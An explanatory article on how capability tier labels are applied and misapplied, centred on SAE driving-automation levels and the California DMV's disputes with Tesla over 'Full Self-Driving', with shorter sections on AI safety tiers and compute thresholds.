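# How capability tier labels for automated vehicles and AI are misapplied

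## What tier labels are and how they go wrong

A tier label is a named or numbered category that places a machine or a computer program on a scale, such as "Level 2" for a driving feature or "High" for an AI model with hazardous abilities in biology. Engineers, companies and lawmakers use these labels as shorthand, and most of the labels bring with them a legal duty, a set of safeguards or a better price. Tesla has used two very different labels for the same software. In early 2021 it was charging customers $10,000 for an option named "Full Self-Driving", but it had written to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates autonomous vehicles there, that the software did not make its cars autonomous. Even after release to all customers, the software would "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature", according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving"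 software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. In one of its letters, Tesla listed things the test version could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather.

The mismatch between name and level continued in 2026. *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that the software was still at Level 2 in August. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's American website was selling it in October as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

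### The parts of a tier label

Every tier label has five parts: the property it sorts by, the cut-off between tiers, the person or body that assigns it, the evidence the assigner needs, and the consequence of the label.

In Tesla's case, the property is the division of driving work between human and machine. The cut-off that mattered is between Level 2, where the human must supervise, and Level 3, where the human may stop. Tesla assigned the label itself, which is called self-classification. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines the levels and states that no complete test for a feature's level exists, so Tesla's evidence was its own knowledge of what it was building. The consequence was legal, because California requires permits for autonomous vehicles but not for Level 2 features, and the DMV had been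 reminding Tesla that it had no deployment permit.

Different people usually supply the different parts of a tier label, and this causes much of the trouble. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote J3016 to standardise vocabulary. It attached no requirements to the levels, and the latest edition notes that the document is not a safety standard. Regulators then added consequences. In draft regulations, the California DMV (2025) defined an automated driving feature as one that operates at SAE Level 3, 4 or 5, so a cut-off that engineers drew for clear communication now helps decide which companies answer to which rules. Members of the public read the label as a promise. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, also treats a feature's level, together with the conditions it is designed for, as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature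 can do. How far buyers can rely on that promise depends on the developer's knowledge and honesty.

### Four schemes and what each one sorts

The SAE levels classify driving features by how the human and the system divide the driving. At Levels 0, 1 and 2 the human is driving, with no sustained help at Level 0, help with either steering or speed at Level 1, and help with both at Level 2. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes the human's job at these levels as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, and the human must take over after an alert. A Level 4 system also works only under defined conditions, but it can bring the car to safety without anyone's help. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a competent human could. Each level applies to a feature rather than the whole car, so a single car might offer cruise control at Level 1, a highway assistant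 at Level 2 and automated valet parking at Level 4. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a new edition issued in September 2026, describes the levels more plainly. Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", became "Driver support for steering AND speed, with continual driver supervision necessary".

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) classify the safeguards around a model rather than its abilities. They are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models. The policy describes certain abilities, called capability thresholds, and when a model reaches one, the company must strengthen its protections to a set standard. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of the model, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard covers misuse by people with access to it, above all for chemical, biological, radiological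 or nuclear weapons. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

High and Critical, by contrast, sort capability directly. They are the two thresholds in the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and they apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. A system at High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A system at Critical must also have them during development, since a model can do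 damage before anyone outside the company uses it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the requirements attached to a rating if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change publicly and the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

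Legal compute thresholds sort AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Lawmakers pick a figure above which extra duties begin. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets one at 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models. Such thresholds are practical because a developer can calculate a model's training compute, often before training has finished, and nobody has to agree first on what a dangerous ability is or how to test for one. But legislators use compute only as a proxy for ability, because they expect the two to be correlated.

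### Four ways a label goes wrong

Overstatement means presenting a system as belonging to a higher tier than it qualifies for. For example, a company overstates if it advertises a shuttle as "fully automated" when the shuttle can drive itself only at low speed around one city centre. That shuttle is Level 4, and full automation is Level 5. Tesla's product name "Full Self-Driving" is close to the 2021 name for Level 5, "Full Driving Automation". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) records that the DMV ruled Tesla's name misleading in December 2025.

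Understatement is the reverse, presenting a system as belonging to a lower tier than the definitions require. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, Widen and Koopman (2021) argue that Tesla labeled the test version of its software Level 2 when it qualified as Level 3 or 4. The same product can therefore be criticized for overstatement in its marketing and understatement to regulators.

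A misreading occurs when a reader takes a correct label to measure something it does not. After a writer at the car magazine Jalopnik criticised Level 2 systems in 2021, several readers replied that Level 2 was a necessary step towards Level 5, as if the numbers graded how well a car drives. The magazine responded with *Lots Of People Seem To Completely Misunderstand The Autonomy Levels* (2021).

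An outdated label was correct until the system or the definition changed. Until October 2024 Anthropic used ASLs for models as well as for safeguards, so a person who now speaks of "an ASL-3 model" is using the older sense. Rules that cite a particular edition of a standard can become outdated in the same way. California's draft regulations cite the April 2021 edition of J3016, which SAE International has since replaced. The new short descriptions don't change what that citation means, because SAE International warns that they are not the definitions. But any later change to the definitions would make the law differ from the standard.

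Distinguishing overstatement from misreading helps because they call for different remedies. A regulator can order a company to stop overstating its product's level, but it can't order the public to stop misreading levels. A marketer can also profit from a misreading without ever stating a false level.

### Why one maker pushes a label both ways

A company can benefit from overstating a product's level to one audience and understating it to another. Buyers and investors pay for autonomy. At the time of the letters to the DMV, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk was telling investors that the technology would turn customers' cars into robotaxis that earn money. Regulators require permits and oversight for autonomy, and a Level 2 feature avoids most of these requirements. Because the company writes both labels and no test can settle the level, little prevents it from doing this unless the two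 audiences compare the labels. In 2021 they could compare them only because PlainSite, a legal transparency website, had obtained and published the correspondence.

Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers have a strong incentive to blur whether a car has supervised automation or a driverless system. His concern is that drivers who overestimate what the car can do will pay less attention to the road. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE levels, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) place the risk of exaggerated marketing in the middle of the scale, where the products now on sale sit and where laypeople find the boundaries hardest to see.

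J3016 bases the level on design intent, meaning what the maker intends the feature to do once in production. A company that intends the finished feature to drive unsupervised therefore cannot call it Level 2 merely because the current version needs watching. This weakens the more charitable account, in which the product name expresses an ambition, the level describes what the customer gets today, and nobody has lied. Tesla avoided this conflict by telling the DMV that the fully released feature would still be Level 2, but then it is hard to see what ambition the name expressed. The public claims also found little support inside the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) reports that CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, talked to DMV officials in March 2021 about Musk's prediction of full autonomy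 that year. Their memo of the conversation reads "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ".

Events in Germany fit the incentive account better than the charitable one, because Tesla offered to tone down the software's name once an approval depended on it. Tesla wanted approval across the EU, but Germany's transport ministry considered the name misleading because the driver remains fully responsible. In talks in September 2026, Tesla offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and Germany agreed to back the application. Lambert noted that the rest of the sales pitch barely changed. On its German page, Tesla still offers to drive the customer "almost anywhere" under supervision, and the last section is still headed "The future is autonomous".

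AI developers also have an incentive, at least on paper, to find that a model falls just short of a higher tier. A rating of High obliges OpenAI to have safeguards ready before release, and crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds means costly security work. Developers probably have some incentive to rate models higher too, since a reputation for powerful models attracts customers.

### Ordered scales and unordered categories

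Statisticians call categories nominal if they have no order and ordinal if they do. Blood groups are nominal because neither A nor B ranks above the other. Exam grades are ordinal because a B ranks above a C, though the gap between them need not equal the gap between a B and an A. With a quantity such as FLOP, one can also say that one model took ten times as much computation as another.

SAE International says that its levels are nominal, that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and that terms like "Level 2.5" should not be used. In one of its examples, airport shuttles that have run without drivers for decades on enclosed tracks count as Level 4. A Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more advanced technology but gets the lower number. The levels don't measure how hard the driving is or how well the system does it. Consumer Reports, the American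 product-testing organisation, warns car buyers that a higher level does not make a car safer.

The levels do have an order in one respect. From 0 to 5 the human has steadily less to do, and SAE International chose to number them in that sequence. The mistake is to carry this order over to the machine's skill, the car's safety or the maker's progress. Many people make this mistake, including some who explain the subject to the public. In *A User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, PAVE, a public education campaign, writes that higher numbers indicate "more capable driving automation technology", and goes on to regret the confusion around the levels. Kim and colleagues observe that people still use the levels as a ranking despite SAE International's explicit statement to the contrary. They attribute part of the wider confusion to J3016's levels, which were written for specialists, now appearing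 in news reports and purchasing decisions.

Some critics blame the wording. The Next Web (2021) compared the levels to those of a video game, which a player completes in order, and objected to carmakers' use of "Level 2 plus", a term with no agreed meaning. Jalopnik would have preferred "class 2". Its better point was that two cars could run identical driving software and still differ in level, if one can get itself out of traffic when something fails and the other can only hand control to the driver. A company therefore need not sell a Level 2 car before a Level 4 one, although the numbering suggests that order.

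The AI schemes differ here because their tiers are ordered. Critical is worse than High, a higher ASL means stricter safeguards, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. Readers can correctly rank these tiers, but only by the property each scheme uses to sort them. A higher ASL is not a higher score for intelligence. Similarly, a larger FLOP count means that training used more computation, but a developer with better methods can build a more capable model with less.

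## How a car's automation level is assigned

A carmaker assigns an SAE level to a driving feature by answering who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something fails, and under what conditions the feature works. The answers describe the finished product the maker has in mind, so an inspector can't determine a prototype's level just by riding in it and watching it drive. This lets a company that is testing an unfinished driverless system call it Level 2 and avoid the rules for higher levels.

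### The questions behind each level

All the questions concern what J3016 calls the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of operating a car in traffic. This includes steering, speed control, spotting and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. SAE International counts a system as driving automation only if it performs some of this work on a sustained basis, responding to events around the car. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with nothing more is at Level 0. A car with ordinary cruise control is also at Level 0, because the system holds a set speed regardless of the traffic ahead. Adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to keep its distance from the one in front, reaches Level 1.

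The maker then checks whether the feature handles steering and speed at the same time. If it does, the feature is at least Level 2 rather than Level 1.

The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is who watches the road, and the legal disputes depend on this boundary. J3016's term for this job is object and event detection and response, or OEDR. A Level 2 feature does a little of it, since it must find the lane markings to steer between them, but the driver must handle the events it can't. If the system does the whole job, the feature is at least Level 3.

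The level also depends on who or what takes over when something such as a sensor breaks, or when the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. The options are to carry on driving or to bring the car to a safe stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. At Level 3 a human, the "fallback-ready user", is responsible for this. That person need not watch the road but must respond to an alert, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert to give them time. SAE International compares this readiness to noticing a ringing telephone, which a person can do without watching it. At Level 4 the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself whenever it has to.

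The last question is about the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day the maker designed the feature for. Features at Levels 1 to 4 all have such limits. A Level 5 feature has none, though it may still pull over when a sensible driver would, such as in a white-out snowstorm. A car can still count as Level 5 even if its maker confines it to the United States for purely legal or business reasons.

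| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, after an alert | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

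These entries are minimums. A Level 3 feature may be able to park the car on the hard shoulder when the shoulder is clear, but it stays at Level 3 because it cannot do so every time. SAE International also presents the questions as a flowchart and notes that nobody can derive the answers empirically.

### Features, not cars

The level assigned this way applies to a feature rather than to the whole vehicle. Under J3016, a car with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature is still a "conventional vehicle", because a person has to drive it for at least part of every trip. The exception is a vehicle designed to run without a driver on every trip, where the feature's level is effectively the vehicle's level too. For all other vehicles, SAE International recommends phrases such as "Level 2 driving automation system-equipped vehicle", which are accurate but cumbersome.

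Even for a single feature, the level number is an incomplete description. J3016 pairs each level with an operational design domain and calls the pair a usage specification. "Level 4" alone covers both a valet-parking function that drives slowly around one garage and a taxi that crosses a city at night.

A feature can have only one level. A system that drives by itself in slow motorway traffic is Level 4 if it can always bring the car to a safe stop unaided, and Level 3 if it sometimes relies on the person in the driver's seat. Each level stands for a strict division of work between person and machine, and a label between two levels leaves that division unclear. SAE International therefore bans fractional levels and "qualified" ones, such as "partial Level 4" for a Level 3 feature that can usually stop itself. J3016 does not mention the marketing label "Level 2+", but the same objection applies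 because the plus sign is a qualifier.

J3016 lists "self-driving" as a deprecated term, along with "autonomous", "unmanned" and "robotic". SAE International advises against such words because they are imprecise, or because people often apply them to Level 1 and Level 2 features. It found that "self-driving" is used for a car with no driver present, a car that nobody is driving, and a car in which a system does any part of the driving. The third use includes cars with adaptive cruise control. California's law regulating "autonomous vehicles" uses another of the deprecated terms.

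### How design intent fixes the level

Section 8.2 of J3016, whose heading begins "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", bases a feature's level on its design intent. Poor performance does not automatically change that level. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 5 feature encounters a road it cannot handle and remains Level 5. In another, the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, and the feature remains Level 3 although nobody is ready to take over. The word "automatically" leaves open how many such failures would show that the maker had chosen the wrong level.

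Basing the level on the intended roles of the driver and the system keeps it stable and lets drivers know from the label what their job is. If the level followed behaviour instead, a driver who looked down at a phone would change the level of a Level 2 feature, and each software fault would change the classification of the whole fleet. However, because the level depends on intended roles, outsiders cannot check it by observation.

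A feature's automation level depends on how its maker intends it to work, even during testing. Suppose two companies test identical prototypes on the same streets. Each car steers, brakes and responds to traffic while an employee at the wheel watches the road and intervenes when the software makes a mistake. The first company plans to sell the feature to motorists who will supervise it, so its prototype is Level 2. The second plans to remove the person when the software is good enough and have the car pull over by itself if something fails, so its prototype is Level 4 from the first day of road testing. SAE International says it is incorrect to classify such a feature as Level 2 simply because testing requires a supervising driver. If the second company had intended to keep a motorist on call to answer alerts, its prototype would have been Level 3.

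Someone in the back seat would see the same thing in both cars. The cars differ in their product plans, engineering targets and internal messages, nearly all of which the company controls. If the second company later gave up on driverless operation and decided to sell its system as driver assistance, the feature would become Level 2 without any change to the code.

### The Level 2 loophole

A car's assigned level affects which rules apply to it. California requires no permit for Level 2 features, so a company can avoid the testing rules for Levels 3 to 5 by keeping a person at the wheel of its prototype, citing that person as proof that the car needs supervision, and declaring the car Level 2.

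The declaration saves the maker a good deal of work. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, as they stood in the final round of changes in January 2026, the maker of an ordinary passenger car must drive at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads with a testing permit before applying to put the car on the market. The DMV's *Express Terms* also requires a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk) and records of collisions, hard braking and system failures.

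In December 2016, Uber was testing what it called "self-driving" cars on California roads, with drivers on board, without complying with the state's testing requirements. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticised the company at the time. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) explains that the wording of the statute had long left a gap. It covered technology with the "capability" to drive without a human's active control or monitoring, and a company could argue that a prototype with a watchful driver has no such capability. Smith responds that the legislature wrote rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, so this category "cannot be a null set", as it would be if a driver's presence exempted a car from the law.

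Smith also offers a reading of the statute that closes the gap. A system under development may be able to drive without supervision but not safely, much as some children can drive a car. On this reading, the law applies because the system can drive unsupervised, even though a human is there because it can't yet do so safely. Smith distinguishes a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Uber's cars had a functional level of driver assistance, but their aspirational level was automated driving.

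The capability reading alone covers too many cars. Many ordinary Level 2 cars could hold a motorway lane for some miles with nobody watching, though they would be dangerous while doing it. Smith separates those cars from Uber's prototypes mostly by the developer's purpose. In 2016 he put Uber on the automated side of "a blurry line" and was less sure about Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system. Both companies relied on a supervising driver and collected data to reach higher levels. But Uber called its cars self-driving, which Tesla did not do at that point, and Uber's cars were on the road to develop the technology, while most people in a Tesla were making ordinary trips.

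### What Tesla told the DMV

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" beta, released to a small group of drivers in October 2020, was harder to classify. Its main new feature, "Autosteer on City Streets", could follow a route through junctions and traffic lights. Ars Technica reported that DMV officials wrote to Tesla in November and December to ask for details.

Tesla based its answer on its plans for the finished feature, because under J3016 the beta's need for supervision did not determine its level. In a December 2020 letter quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, wrote that the company did "not expect significant enhancements in OEDR" (object and event detection and response) or other changes that would make the system responsible for the entire driving task. The driver would still have to complete the OEDR in the final release, so it would still be Level 2. If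 the letter described Tesla's plans accurately, the classification was correct.

Tesla also distinguished City Streets from any future driverless product. According to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2*, Williams wrote that Tesla would develop "true autonomous features (SAE Levels 3+)" through its usual iterative process and begin testing them at an unspecified later date.

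In an interview that same December, Ars Technica noted, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he was "extremely confident" that the company's cars would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021. His forecast was compatible with Tesla's letter to the DMV only if the company expected to build, test and release a separate driverless product within about a year, and it had told the DMV that testing of such a product had not begun. DMV officials themselves raised Musk's Level 5 messaging in a March 2021 call with Tesla's software director, CJ Moore, according to the memo that Electrek quotes. Moore's answer supported the letter and contradicted Musk.

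California DMV's record of the call, *Tesla AP City Streets Update* (2021), lists 824 cars in the pilot, 753 belonging to employees and 71 to other people. Because about nine out of ten participants worked for Tesla, the pilot looks a lot like a test programme. The cars had covered more than 153,000 miles in 37 states, with most of the participants in California, and Tesla was about to expand the group to roughly 1,600.

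Smith concluded in December 2021 that California should have required Tesla to follow the state's testing rules for its beta software. He agreed with Tesla that the beta was functionally Level 2, but argued that the company was using selected customers to test a system it meant to make fully self-driving. By then Tesla had adopted the term "self-driving", and the label "beta" indicated that development was unfinished. Musk had explained the public release by saying that internal staff could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions. Tesla warned participants that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel. California law similarly describes test drivers as people who monitor the car and can take over immediately, and it allows them to be employees, contractors or "other persons designated by the manufacturer".

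The federal regulator, NHTSA, also did not treat the "beta" label as decisive. In an October 2021 letter to Tesla, it noted that drivers could use the software on public roads despite the label, and were doing so (NHTSA, 2021).

### Widen and Koopman's case for Level 4

Smith could accept the level Tesla assigned and still hold that the testing law applied, but Widen and Koopman disputed the level. Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, first set out the reasoning in a blog post. He and Widen then developed it into an analysis that, by Koopman's summary, puts the FSD beta at Level 4.

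Koopman applies section 8.2 to Tesla and argues that if the company intends the production feature to work without relying on a human driver for safety, the beta is already Level 4. He argues that a company is either deploying a Level 2 feature or testing a Level 4 one, and cannot claim whichever is more convenient. He cites the name "Full Self-Driving", promotional videos and statements about future robotaxis as evidence of Tesla's intent. He does not count Tesla's instruction that drivers must pay attention at all times, because the same instruction would be right for both a finished Level 2 product and a Level 4 prototype.

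The two classifications also call for different safety precautions. A company testing a Level 4 prototype should use skilled safety drivers, for whom SAE has a separate standard, J3018. A company deploying a Level 2 feature has to show that the car is acceptably safe with ordinary motorists, including those who become complacent. If Widen and Koopman are right, Tesla was asking members of the public to test an unfinished Level 4 system, a job that calls for trained drivers.

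Tesla's letters are evidence for the other side. In them Tesla, the only party that can set the level under J3016, directly states its intent and describes a final product with a supervising driver. J3016's definition of a feature also supports Tesla's position. SAE International defines a feature as a system's "design-specific functionality at a given level of driving automation", so a supervised city-driving feature and its unsupervised successor are two features, even if they share most of their hardware and software. On that reading, Tesla could sell the first at Level 2 while hoping to build the second, and Musk's forecasts would concern only the second.

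Any developer could make the same claim. Uber could have described its supervised prototype as a complete Level 2 feature and the robotaxi as a later one. The rule about test vehicles would then have no effect, because every prototype would count as a finished lower-level product until its driver was removed. For the rule to work, there has to be some evidence that the supervised version is a product in its own right, with its own design targets. Tesla had some, since it was already selling the package to ordinary customers and its software director was telling the DMV that full autonomy was not close. But the package's name described the successor, and Tesla's chief executive spoke of the cars already on the road as the future robotaxis.

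Tesla still classed the software as Level 2 in the summer of 2026, consistent with the prediction in the letter. A Level 4 project running years late would also still have been classed as Level 2, so this does not settle the matter.

A finding of Level 4 would not by itself have shown that Tesla broke a rule. SAE International describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", so failing to meet the definition of Level 4, for example, does not make a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe". Koopman likewise calls his post a technical analysis, not a legal one. Any legal consequence had to come from California's statute and regulations, which gave Tesla another defence. The regulations in force in 2021 referred to an older edition of J3016, and Smith points out that this edition lacked the sentence about test vehicles that the design-intent argument relies on most.

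Widen and Koopman's reading of the standard is therefore sound, but their conclusion depends on a claim about Tesla's plans that the public evidence supports but does not prove. Product roadmaps and engineering requirements might have settled the question. In the published letters and memos, the DMV asked good questions and Tesla replied with its own account.

### California's rules since April 2026

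California has since rewritten its definition of an autonomous vehicle, which was central to these disputes. The state approved the new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The definition now covers vehicles that are "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. Because the regulation itself now includes design intent, the DMV no longer has to find it in a section of an engineering document. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a vehicle can be an autonomous test vehicle whether or not a person monitors it and takes over when necessary, so a company in Uber's 2016 position would have little left to argue.

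California's definition of a test vehicle changed between the first draft and the final text in a way that matters for beta software in customers' cars. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes a first draft that defined a test vehicle as one "operated solely by the manufacturer" for testing. Under that wording, Tesla could have argued that its customers, not Tesla, were operating the cars. The adopted definition covers any autonomous vehicle that anyone operates for testing.

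Manufacturers still classify their own cars first, but the California DMV may now also use any other relevant information to decide whether a car has Level 3, 4 or 5 features. The regulation's examples include demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and media sources. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says officials added these examples to show companies what kind of evidence could count. An executive's interview about robotaxis, for instance, could count against a lawyer's letter saying the car is Level 2.

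The definition in California DMV's adopted text leaves room for dispute. Its first sentence still describes a vehicle that "is capable of" operating without human control or monitoring, and only the second mentions design goals. A company could argue that its car must satisfy both sentences and that an unfinished prototype fails the first. The natural reply would be Smith's distinction between being able to drive and being able to drive safely.

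The regulation also specifies which edition of J3016 applies. Earlier rules, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* (2018), cited the April 2021 version "as may be revised". The new definition cites the same version without those words, so the September 2026 edition does not affect it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE PAS 22736, and the two bodies prepared the 2021 editions together. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about that work, the speaker said the joint version showed that the two bodies agreed on the fundamentals. ISO's catalogue still lists the 2021 text, with an October 2025 note that it is due for revision. Until ISO revises it, companies that consult the ISO document will be reading an older edition than those that consult the latest J3016.

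Advanced Level 2 systems remain outside the permit rules, no matter how much of the driving they do. The older deployment rule explicitly excluded driver assistance, as the superseded passage in the California DMV's text shows, and the new definition has much the same effect because it begins at Level 3. Other state law regulates these systems more lightly. Sellers of new cars with partial automation must give buyers a notice of what the feature can and cannot do, and a notice is also required when a software update adds such a feature. A bill before the California Legislature in the 2025–2026 session proposed crash reports for Level 2 cars as well. But a company that sincerely intends to keep the driver responsible can continue refining a city-driving feature on public streets, with its customers at the wheel, without ever applying for a testing permit.

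## How carmakers overstate automation levels in marketing

A carmaker can overstate a feature's automation level without advertising a false SAE number. It can give a Level 2 feature a name that suggests the car drives itself, as Tesla did with "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". It can invent a tier that is not in SAE's J3016 standard, such as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", so that the feature seems close to Level 3. It can also advertise capabilities it expects from future software as if the car on sale already had them.

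Each technique gives a regulator a different problem. A product name rarely states a fact outright, so the regulator has to show what a reasonable buyer takes it to mean. An invented tier has no definition that the regulator can test the product against. A forecast can't be false on the day of sale unless its wording also describes the present. The California DMV's false-advertising case against Tesla involved both names and forecasts, and took more than four years.

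### The accusations against Tesla

The DMV began examining Tesla's marketing in May 2021, two months after its call with the company's software director about the beta. WardsAuto reports that the DMV filed two formal accusations in July 2022 with California's Office of Administrative Hearings, where judges hear cases that state agencies bring against licence holders. One concerned Tesla's licence to manufacture cars and the other its licence to sell them. The agency amended the accusations in November 2023.

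The California DMV's objections covered written marketing from May 2021 onwards, most of it on Tesla's website. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence describing a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It said that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not in December 2025.

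The DMV based part of its case on general consumer law and on rules against false advertising of vehicles. It also invoked section 24011.5 of the state's Vehicle Code, which bans misleading marketing of partially automated features. The legislature had passed that section during the dispute.

Tesla had already told the DMV in letters that its city-driving software was Level 2, so the true level of the features was not at issue. The agency could compare the advertising with the company's own classification without having to prove design intent.

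### Tesla's defence

In its formal answer, Tesla (2023) denied every allegation and argued that the proceeding violated its rights to free speech and to a jury trial. It called section 24011.5 unconstitutional, saying it restricts a good deal of speech that is truthful and not misleading.

Tesla also argued that the DMV had waited too long. The agency had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. It had investigated Tesla's advertising once in 2014 and twice in 2017 without taking action. According to Tesla, nobody at the DMV had said that the names were a problem until July 2022, and the company took this silence as approval.

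Tesla's best evidence for this argument was a regulation that the DMV drafted in 2016. Under the draft, using terms such as "self-driving", "automated" or "auto-pilot" in a way likely to make a reasonably prudent person believe a vehicle was autonomous would have counted as advertising it as autonomous. The DMV deleted those terms from the final version, and Tesla concluded that the rules did not prohibit them. The deletion shows that officials considered naming the terms and chose not to, but it does not allow companies to mislead people with them. It also has little bearing on a statute that the legislature passed years later.

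According to WardsAuto, Tesla also called the term "self-driving" "aspirational" rather than deceptive, and pointed to disclaimers that the features require "active human supervision". TTNews' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports that Tesla's lawyers accused the DMV of taking statements out of context and ignoring these warnings.

Administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) notes that she did not rule on the merits at that stage.

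### The hearing and the judge's reasoning

Cox heard the case on 21–25 July 2025. The DMV presented examples from Tesla's website, emails and social media, and user complaints. It argued that an average consumer understands "self-driving" to mean full autonomy. It wanted Tesla's licences suspended and owners compensated. Cox also considered surveys of people who had seen the marketing.

In her proposed decision of 20 November, Cox found both names misleading but for different reasons. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* describes the decision in detail, though its writers are openly hostile to Tesla's marketing. Tesla had long said that "Autopilot" refers to aircraft systems, which do much of the flying but still need a pilot. Cox accepted that the name was not "unambiguously false" but found it unlawful because a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the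 driver's constant, undivided attention. She placed it in a "long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguous words to mislead customers while keeping some ability to deny the misleading meaning. On this reasoning, a carmaker cannot defend a name merely by showing that it has an innocent meaning.

Cox found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, though it had charged thousands of dollars for the product under that name.

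Tesla's marketing described trips that required no action from the driver. Tesla defended this sentence as a statement of future intent, but Cox rejected the defense because the sentence was in the present tense. The same marketing suggested that only "legal reasons" kept the cars from full autonomy, which would lead a reader to think the engineering was finished.

Tesla stated in its warnings that the driver must supervise, but Cox still found a violation, so a correct statement in the small print or the manual was not enough to make up for a misleading name. She also noted that Tesla had already changed its wording more than once, and concluded that changing it again would not be a great burden.

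Tesla called a suspension "draconian", but Cox recommended suspending both licences for 30 days because she saw no reason to believe that Tesla would otherwise stop. She declined to order compensation because nobody had shown any measurable financial loss.

### The reduced penalty and Tesla's new wording

The DMV adopted Cox's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". If Tesla did not, the DMV would suspend its dealer licence for 30 days. The 60-day figure comes from the DMV's announcement, though several news reports put it at 90.

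The order required Tesla to drop only the name "Autopilot", which Cox considered ambiguous. It did not cover "Full Self-Driving Capability", which she considered plainly false, because Tesla had already changed that name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla could therefore keep using the words "Full Self-Driving".

Tesla could also have avoided the suspension by confirming that its cars could operate without active human monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). A car that can do this is above Level 2, so Tesla would have brought itself under the permit rules. The DMV was in effect asking Tesla to describe its cars the same way to buyers and regulators.

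Tesla responded that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". That is hard to reconcile with WardsAuto's report that the DMV's evidence at the hearing included user complaints.

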